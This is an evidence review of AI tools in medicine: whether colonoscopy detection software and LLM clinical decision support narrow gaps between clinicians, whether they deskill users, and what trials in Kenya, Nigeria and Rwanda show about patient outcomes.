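| Taiwan, juniors and seniors | 47.9% → 58.0% | 55.4% → 58.7% | 7.5 → 0.7 |
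| Melbourne, four doctors and two | 29.0% → 41.9% | 64.2% → 58.1% | 35.2 → 16.2 |
| Rural hospital, lowest and highest doctor | 28.3% → 30.4% | 31.2% → 40.1% | 2.9 → 9.8 |
| Single centre, low and high detectors | 19.3% → 20.0% | 39.2% → 45.8% | 19.9 → 25.8 |

The best evidence for narrowing comes from Taiwan, where juniors and seniors both worked with and without the device and patients were randomly assigned to it. But the juniors gained only about 7 points more than the seniors, and the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. The Melbourne result is less convincing because patients were older after the device arrived, and among those who came for screening or surveillance, the weaker group's ADR rose only from 47% to 50%.

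ADR can also hide improvement among strong doctors, because it counts a patient with one adenoma the same as a patient with five. The two strongest Melbourne doctors' ADR did not rise, but the average number of adenomas they found per patient went from 0.90 to 2.08. Their colleagues' average barely changed.

The Veterans Health Administration study, with 816 doctors, is stronger evidence than these four together. Its finding that doctors gained about equally also fits how the device works. A doctor who draws the camera back too fast, or does not look behind the folds, shows the software less of the colon wall. If CADe corrects only lapses of attention, which good doctors also have, differences in how thoroughly doctors expose the colon wall will remain.

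### Are the extra adenomas worth finding?

If the usual link between ADR and cancer holds for adenomas that CADe finds, a 5-point rise in every doctor's ADR would cut their patients' risk of interval cancer by about 14%. The gap in risk between patients of weak and strong doctors would shrink by the same percentage, even though the gap in ADR would not change, because an equal percentage cut prevents more cancers where the risk is higher.

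But the link comes from doctors who found more adenomas by their own efforts. Their thoroughness probably also helped them find large or flat growths, which are more dangerous or easier to miss. CADe mostly adds tiny adenomas. In Taiwan the increase came mainly from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, and doctors found about as many advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones) with the device as without it. Soleymanjahi's meta-analysis also found little difference in the number of advanced growths, according to HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (2024). Dominitz points to other research in which CADe did increase the detection of advanced polyps, but his own study lacked the data on polyp size needed to test this.

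Finding more small growths has drawbacks. In Hong Kong, the share of patients who had harmless tissue removed rose from 35.0% to 52.1% with CADe. In Taiwan, 10.4% of the CADe patients would have been due for another colonoscopy within three to five years under American guidelines, compared with 7.2% of the others. Those extra colonoscopies take up appointments that other patients need. The American Gastroenterological Association neither recommends nor discourages routine use of CADe, partly for these reasons.

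It is also uncertain whether CADe helps doctors find sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer but that ADR does not count. The veterans' doctors did not find more of them with CADe, and neither did doctors in Taiwan or Hong Kong. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* did report more per colonoscopy (0.30 against 0.19). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a 2026 analysis of 48 randomised trials, estimated that GI Genius, the device the veterans' hospitals used, makes doctors 25% more likely to find one. The benefit may be real in trials but too small to see in routine care. The first studies of ADR seemed to suggest the same pattern before the veterans' study.

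There is little evidence on cancer itself. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records by Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues. Doctors diagnosed interval cancer in 0.11% of patients who had a colonoscopy in 2022–2025 and 0.21% of those who had one in 2015–2019. The analysis compared two periods, not colonoscopies with and without AI, and Butt warns that practice improved in other ways over the same time. Some of the later patients may also have had less time to develop a cancer. The records showed adenomas in only 3.6% of the later patients, a small fraction of the rate in any trial, so they must have missed most of the adenomas doctors found.

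The veterans' study also does not settle whether doctors who get used to CADe find fewer adenomas without it. Calafiore reports that a large cluster-randomised trial in Europe is now measuring whether CADe reduces colorectal cancer cases and deaths.

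## Does using AI erode clinicians' own skill, and whose?

The simple model of advice assumes that a clinician's baseline skill is fixed. If working with a tool changes that skill, the gaps between clinicians will also change, and a trial that tests clinicians only while they are using the tool will not detect this.

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with a tool. A doctor who trains with the tool from the start may never gain the ability, which *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) calls never-skilling. Deskilling would narrow the gap in unaided skill between junior and senior doctors by making seniors worse, while never-skilling would widen it, at least until the seniors retired.

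Deskilling is also easier to detect and treat than never having learned the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that a deskilled doctor's performance falls below the level recorded in earlier assessments, and that the obvious remedy is to restore the practice the tool displaced. A doctor who never had the skill has no earlier score to compare with.

### How a tool could weaken its user

Lack of practice is the slowest of the proposed mechanisms. According to *AI as Teammate*, each decision to leave a task to the software may be reasonable, but together these decisions erode the skill. *Ontological deskilling* (2026), a survey of theories of the problem, adds that doctors shift from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it.

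A change in attention could affect a doctor's performance much faster than years of disuse. A doctor who is used to seeing a box appear around each polyp may start to wait for the box instead of searching the colon wall. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when computer-aided detection (CADe) was on. A doctor could probably recover a habit of searching sooner than an ability lost through disuse.

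The tool hides part of either kind of loss. In the simple model's example, a tool that is right 80% of the time raises a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 75%. If the doctor's own accuracy then falls to 60%, accuracy with the tool falls only to 70%. The tool's entire benefit has gone, because the doctor is back to the original 70%. But a hospital that compared the doctor's current results with and without the tool would find a 10-point difference, and might conclude that the tool had become more valuable.

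### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The first direct evidence from patients came from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres installed CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided colonoscopies from before and after the installation. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

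In the roughly three months before the installation, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after exposure to AI was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

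The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports an ADR of 25.3% among 734 patients on days when the software was on. That was 3 points above the unaided rate in the same months and 3 points below the unaided rate before the software arrived. The doctors may have lost skill and the software made up for half of the loss, much as in the model. Or something else may have lowered detection for every patient that winter, while the software added a small gain. Either 3-point difference could also be due to chance.

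Changes in patients' age and sex do not explain the fall in ADR. The median age fell from 62 to 59 after the installation, which would lower the ADR, but the share of men, who have more adenomas, rose. The unadjusted odds ratio was about 0.73, so adjustment made the apparent effect slightly larger. Missing information about why patients had colonoscopies is a bigger problem. The records lacked the reason for 35% of patients before the installation and 40% after. In a Norwegian study of CADe, doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of those who came because of symptoms. A modest change in the mix of these patients could therefore move the ADR by a few percentage points.

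Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382 after the installation, so fatigue or shorter appointments could have lowered detection. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report withdrawal times, which would have shown whether doctors were drawing the camera back faster. The earlier period fell mostly in autumn and the later one in winter, and the study had no comparison clinic without the software to show what would have happened anyway. Sánchez therefore classes the result as a signal, his term for evidence from a single study or a design open to other explanations.

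*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to square with the study's other outcomes, because neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. The point about adenomas per colonoscopy is weak. They fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as ADR, but the researchers measured them less precisely (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas did hold steady, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. If the doctors did get worse, the extra growths they missed were mostly the small ones that CADe is best at marking.

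The study also cannot show whose skill fell, or whether the weakest or the strongest doctors lost more. Most of the doctors had a lower ADR after the installation, but each did only about 42 unaided colonoscopies before it and 34 after. An ADR based on so few patients has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that deskilling might have distorted earlier trials of CADe. If doctors in a trial use the software on some patients and work unaided on others, their unaided work may have become worse, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. That bias cannot explain the gain in the Veterans Health Administration, where the comparison facilities had no devices.

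### Japan and Norway

A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed computer-aided detection (CADe) in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They classed doctors as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate (ADR) had been at least 25% before CADe arrived, and as low detectors otherwise.

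They tracked each group with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up results case by case, so a sustained run above or below an expected rate appears as a rising or falling line. Both groups improved with CADe. Without it, the high detectors' learning curves accelerated, while the low detectors' did not change significantly.

The gap in unaided skill between clinicians may therefore have grown. Regression to the mean does not explain the pattern, since it would have narrowed the gap. The high detectors may have learned from the software where polyps tend to hide, while the low detectors relied on it instead of looking. But a cumulative sum can keep rising when a doctor merely stays above the expected rate, and the researchers interpret the high detectors' curves as showing that they maintained a higher ADR, so they may have kept their lead without extending it. The study also excluded novices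 and had no comparison group of doctors who never used CADe, so any improvement could have come from three more years of practice.

The patients were also imperfectly matched. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in patients examined without CADe and 16 in those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If the unaided group was sicker, it may also have had more adenomas to find, which would make the doctors' unaided work look better than it was.

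Doctors did not stop using the software altogether in either study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before CADe, with it, and after its removal. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that Norway's national registry uses in place of the ADR.

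| Doctors | Measure | Unaided, before CADe | With CADe | Unaided, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | ADR | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

CADe helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, three ended with higher detection rates than before CADe and three with lower ones. One of the weakest went from 11.6% before CADe to 13.0% with it and 9.4% afterwards, while another went from 14.3% to 22.0% and then 27.7%. Individual rates based on 50 to 120 colonoscopies are noisy, but these two doctors show why a group average is a poor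 guide to the variation between doctors.

The Norwegian trial makes a large and lasting loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a smaller one. Its uncertainty ranges include a fall of about 5 points in either group. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which the Polish doctors may have started to miss.

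Pedersen and colleagues, who include Mori, suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors worked unaided between days with the software, whereas the Norwegians worked unaided after it had been removed. A temporary loss would fit a change in attention better than a loss of ability, since doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. It would also mean that the risk is greatest in clinics where the software is available only some of the time.

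### Doctors who learn with the tool

Never-skilling is harder to study because researchers need to compare doctors who trained with AI to doctors who trained without it, and test both groups unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with six doctors in Poland, three of whom learned colonoscopy with CADe and three without. In each doctor's first 1,000 independent colonoscopies, done without the software, the ADR was 35.5% for the doctors trained with CADe and 30.3% for the others. The CADe-trained doctors also found sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the others.

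The results suggest that CADe taught the trainees something. Those trained with it spent about 9 minutes inspecting the colon, compared with 8 for the others, and Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught them to look more carefully. But withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients, and the researchers did not randomise the doctors. The comparison is also less precise than one would expect from 6,000 patients, because it is between two groups of only three doctors. If the standard deviation between new doctors' adenoma detection rates were 7 points, two such groups would differ by 5 points or more over a third of the time by chance.

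Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight residents in Brescia, Italy, to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with the AI's scores always on display. The AI reduced their errors, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with its scores always on display, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also tended to resist the AI's larger mistakes. But the residents never went back to working alone, so the study shows how well they used the tool, but not whether using it improved or eroded their own skill.

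There is a little more evidence from medical students. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, described in the scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, students who trained with AI got better at spotting hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. That would narrow the gap in unaided skill, although some of the low scorers' improvement may be regression to the mean. Dao and colleagues found no significant benefit for chest X-rays, but their students practised on 15 cases, compared with 100 in the hip-fracture experiment. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled four trials of AI imaging aids with 176 students and found no clear effect on clinical skills.

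How learners use the tool may matter as much as whether they have it. The best evidence comes from people who are not clinicians. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned online participants to solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning. In the second, better controlled experiment, participants who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. In the first experiment, the AI group also skipped problems more often.

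The loss was concentrated in the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect who they were, although both groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand. The session also lasted only about 15 minutes and tested fractions rather than medical skill. Still, a resident who asks an LLM for the diagnosis probably gets less practice than one who asks it to criticise a diagnosis they have already made.

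### When lost skill reaches patients

A doctor who always has a good tool may lose some unaided skill without much harm. In a letter on the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame of video may spend more on exposing the whole colon wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

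Staff in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey of emergency doctors and their colleagues who treat patients remotely, feared that doctors used to relying on the software would feel helpless if a fault made it unavailable. Outages are usually short. Cases outside the tool's range are a more regular problem, because the software is on but does not help. In Norway, 13% of the patients had inflammatory bowel disease, and Pedersen and colleagues warn that the software's training images may not have included the abnormal tissue such patients develop. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current devices do not warn doctors when they have left part of the colon wall unseen. A doctor who has stopped searching independently would miss more in both situations.

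Differences between clinics could grow when doctors move. Suppose two clinics employ doctors who are right 70% of the time unaided, and only one clinic has the tool from the earlier example. At first its doctors reach 75%, so the gap between the clinics is 5 points. After some years, their accuracy falls to 60% unaided and 70% with the tool. If the other clinic then replaces its doctors with doctors from there, its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. The gap between the clinics is now 10 points, and it is due entirely to the software, since all the doctors are equally skilled.

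This may have happened on a small scale in the Polish clinics, where the ADR was 25.3% or 22.4% depending on the date of the examination. The date made no such difference before the software arrived.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate monitoring of doctors' results with and without it. Practice alone may not be enough. Doctors in the Polish study did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided after the AI was installed, and their unaided ADR still fell, if the fall was real. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Hospitals that always have the software also have little incentive to pay for a solution, because much of the benefit would go to patients at the clinics where their doctors work next.

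## Does AI raise care in clinics with few doctors?

Many of the colonoscopy doctors had decades of specialist experience, but in much of the world the person who examines and treats the patient is not a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of study and a supervised internship deliver much of primary care. In remote areas, a patient's only contact with the health system is often a community health worker. Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) describes these workers travelling long distances and making complex decisions with little or no electricity or internet.

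Patients who reach a clinic may still get poor care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. A clinic cannot hire specialists quickly, but it could give its staff an LLM. In Agweyu and colleagues' Kenyan trial, the LLM cost an average of US$0.04 per patient. The simple model of advice predicts the largest gains where clinicians perform furthest below the tool, so an LLM that reached every clinic might narrow the gaps in quality between countries and between health workers and doctors.

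### Written cases in five countries

*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* tested this prediction in a randomised trial of 249 physicians in Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands, who worked through written primary care cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4o. Access to GPT-4o raised scores by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands, so the gaps between countries shrank, especially between Kenya and the Netherlands. The Kenyan gain was about 11 points larger than the Dutch one, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

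GPT-4o narrowed the spread of physicians' scores in Kenya but widened it in Indonesia. Physicians who used GPT-4o more gained more, and some who had no access did better than some who had it. Unequal use could therefore explain the wider spread in Indonesia, although heavy users may also have differed in other ways.

The narrowing between countries depends on physicians in all three having the tool. It also depends on fair scoring. According to *The Big Unknown*, the trial's registration record, graders used guidelines suited to each setting. If the Kenyan guidelines were easier to satisfy, the remaining gap would look smaller than it is. A companion paper, *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning*, reports that physicians in all three countries got better at gathering information and planning treatment, but only the Kenyans and Indonesians got better at diagnosis. Every participant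 was a physician, so the trial did not test the tool with the clinical officers whom most Kenyan patients see.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger gain from a trial in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians trained in AI worked through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to an LLM scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only the usual references. The LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians with access to it. LUMS, the researchers' university, identifies the model as GPT-4o.

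The American physicians in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues barely improved with GPT-4. The Pakistani physicians improved more partly because they had more room to improve. But they also closed about 70% of the gap between their unaided score and the LLM's, while the Americans closed about 11%. The Pakistani physicians may have trusted the advice more, or their training may have taught them to use it better. We can't tell which from this trial, because the physicians without the LLM had the same training. Greater willingness to accept advice also makes physicians more vulnerable to bad advice, as the planted errors in the other Pakistani trial showed.

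For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. The researchers kept 5,609 questions and collected answers from local general practitioners, nurses and five LLMs. Experts rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions on 11 measures, such as whether they left out important information.

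All five LLMs beat the local clinicians on every measure. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o scored highest, averaging about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. An LLM's answer in English cost US$0.0035, compared with US$5.43 for a general practitioner's, though consulting rates probably inflated the second figure. The LLMs scored 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still beat the clinicians, except for Meditron, whose Kinyarwanda answers were unusable.

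The quality of the LLMs' answers also varied less by topic. Gemini-2's average score ranged from 4.32 to 4.63, while the nurses' ranged from 3.24 on family planning to 4.08 on maternal and newborn health.

Rutunda and colleagues caution that the raters seemed to favour the LLMs' longer and more structured answers. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but 3.38 for including everything important. The study did not test whether health workers would follow the advice or whether patients would get better.

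### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most extensive tests in real clinics come from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In 2019–2020 Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic records, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Other efforts to improve quality also contributed to the rise. But the rules covered few of the problems officers saw, and in February 2024 Penda added an LLM, called AI Consult, that could comment on any visit.

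Officers had to click a button to use the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which the LLM gave advice. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The LLM gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. However, a risk in the officer's original notes disappeared completely in 118 visits. The tool probably did more good than harm, but only narrowly, because officers accepted more than half of the harmful recommendations.

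The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, GPT-4o reads it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can reject the advice.

Penda gave this version to half its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. AI prevented a diagnostic error in about one of every 18 visits and a treatment error in about one of every 14. These figures imply that about 35% of visits without AI had a diagnostic error and 55% had a treatment error, while about 29% of visits with AI still had a diagnostic error and 48% had a treatment error.

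Patients' own reports differed less between the two groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The officers may also have learned from the tool. Their work triggered a red alert, before any correction, in 45% of the AI group's visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. The drop could mean their skills improved rather than declined, but they may partly have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging officers to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed it might gain less.

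### The trial with 9,691 patients

The 2025 study did not assign clinicians at random, so Agweyu and colleagues followed it with a cluster-randomised trial, in which each cluster was a clinical officer and that officer's patients. They randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to provide usual care without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients without knowing which officers had AI, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each event.

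Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds ratio was about 1.08, slightly in favour of usual care. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which leans towards AI, with an uncertainty range of 0.55 to 1.08.

The two figures point in opposite directions because the clinics supplied different shares of each group's patients. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients with AI but 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. To see how this can reverse a result, suppose AI cuts treatment failure by a quarter at each of two clinics, but Clinic A has sicker patients and supplies most of the AI group.

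| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| B | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, yet the totals make AI look harmful.

The main analysis in the Kenyan trial adjusted only for clinic and officer, so differences between clinics or between officers must account for the reversal. An officer with many patients and a high failure rate can also distort the raw totals, but counts as only one of 103 officers in the adjusted analysis.

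The adjusted figure is the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but it does not establish a benefit, because the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical method pulls uncertain estimates for single clinics towards the overall average.

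The records improved much more clearly. When experts rated 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. Care for common problems hardly changed. Among the patients with a fever of at least 38 °C whose treatment the researchers checked, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with AI and 79% without. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the relevant patients with AI and 5.5% without. Spending on antibiotics fell by about US$0.15 per patient, which is more than the LLM cost to run, but that cost excludes the rest of the system.

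Officers often did not fully follow good advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, so they fully followed at most about 21% of the alerts that the panel judged sound. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The trial cannot show whether AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak officers, because its planned subgroup analyses compared patients by age, condition and time of visit, not officers by baseline skill. It also doesn't show whether AI would narrow the gap between clinics. Penda already audits its officers and gives them regular feedback, so Agweyu and colleagues expect that a weaker clinic could gain more from the tool. But a weaker clinic might also lack the managers and computers that made the tool usable at Penda.

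### Two verdicts on the same plans in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' opinions of the paperwork with the opinions of doctors who had met the patient. In the study, 21 community health extension workers, who train for three years, saw 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both plans without being told which one had followed the LLM's advice.

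The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. They reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's advice reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The advice made no difference to missed diagnoses. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while the number of tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

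The share of plans that risked the most serious loss of health fell by about one percentage point from 3%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. If the effect is real, the LLM slightly narrowed the spread of quality by making the worst plans less common, though it hardly changed the average.

Three academic physicians from Kano also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, with two physicians reviewing each patient's plans. The researchers had chosen these patients because the clinic's physician saw serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans.

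| Share of plans with | Academic reviewers: original → revised | Physicians who saw the patient: original → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4% → 47.6% | 93.2% → 89.6% |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50.0% → 37.5% | 90.5% → 85.5% |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% → 11.7% | 47.1% → 40.6% |

Only the academic reviewers' ratings improved by a statistically significant amount. With just 59 patients, the two groups' ratings differ less than they appear to, especially on long-term harm. But when asked which plan would do less harm, the academics clearly favoured the revised one, while the clinic's physicians did not.

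Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics valued this more than the clinic's physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the clinic's physicians may have known from meeting the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to last.

Laboratory tests offered a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The LLM's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, an improvement because only 2.6% of patients had malaria in the dry season. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, but only one of each was positive. The clinic's physicians, like the health workers, failed to order a test for about nine in ten of the patients with anaemia, so a plan closer to the physician's was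 not always better.

Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort the LLM's advice. The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed 34% of the suggestions overall, including about 37% of those that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away.

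A health worker who approves every change is therefore a weak safeguard against bad advice. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

### Why better notes did not mean healthier patients

The LLM and the reviewers both rely mainly on the clinician's notes, so if the clinician never asks about a symptom, neither can take it into account. At Penda, officers could also copy parts of the LLM's advice into the record, so some of the improvement in the notes may have come from the LLM's wording, with no change in what the patient received. Korom and colleagues found 22% fewer treatment errors when GPT-4.1 judged the same kind of records, compared with 13% fewer when human reviewers did. The difference may arise simply because an LLM rates notes more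 favorably when another LLM has influenced them.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much missing information matters by replacing the health worker's account of the patient's symptoms and examination with the physician's. They kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan, and asked the LLM for new advice. The number of laboratory test suggestions per patient that agreed with the physician rose from 0.37 to 0.47, and the number that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The LLM's drug suggestions barely changed, and overall it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. A poor history and examination were therefore part of the problem, but probably a small part. The physician's notes may have been incomplete too.

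Advice also helps less where tests and drugs are in short supply. A reminder to test for malaria will not help a rural clinic that has no malaria tests, nor will a recommendation for a drug it does not stock. Shortages cannot be the main explanation for the results in Nairobi and Kano, because both networks are better equipped than most public clinics, and the Kano clinics had access to a laboratory. Even so, with AI, Penda's officers tested only 5.1% of the patients they identified as at risk of diabetes, compared with 5.8% without it. Whether cost, time or habit kept them from testing, the advice did not change it.

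Bad outcomes are also rare in primary care, even when mistakes are common. In the 2025 study, about 55% of visits without AI contained a treatment error, but only 4.3% of patients were not feeling better a few days later. Many of the errors must have been minor, or the patients recovered anyway. Even if treatment errors had caused every one of these poor outcomes, the study's 13% reduction in errors would have lowered the share of unwell patients only to about 3.7%. The actual share with AI was 3.8%, so the disappointing result for patients was about the best that the reduction in errors could have produced.

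Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, with 9,000 patients. The trial's best estimate was a smaller fall, from 2.0% to 1.5%, which would take roughly 42,000 patients to detect by the same method. Deaths and hospital stays matter more to patients but affected only 0.3% to 0.4% of those in the trial. Detecting a modest change in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that outside researchers ran for the team.

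A 14-day follow-up is also too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, which do most of their damage over years. In Kano, the clearest improvement the academic reviewers saw concerned high blood pressure, and even a larger version of the Kenyan trial could have missed a benefit of that kind. The Nigerian study could not measure the LLM's effect on patients' outcomes, because the physicians treated everyone and no patient received a plan that the LLM had influenced.

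### Health workers who were already right

AI may have little room to improve decisions in some places. The global health organisation PATH ran a study in Rwanda comparing community health workers' decisions about whether to send a patient to a clinic with those of LLMs. According to the published protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a panel of general practitioners judged both from transcripts of the consultations. Nate Miller, who tracks AI in community health programmes, reports that the health workers were right 97.9% of the time and that no LLM did better, though the best came close.

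A perfect tool could therefore have corrected at most about two decisions in every 100. A tool slightly less accurate than the workers could have made their decisions worse if they had followed it without judgement. The result is consistent with the Rwandan comparison in which LLMs beat doctors and nurses, since writing a full answer to an open question is much harder than deciding whether to refer someone. The Rwandan workers also had help from a government smartphone app that leads them through diagnostic protocols step by step, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*. Still, if few patients needed a referral, the workers could have scored highly overall while failing to refer some of the sickest.

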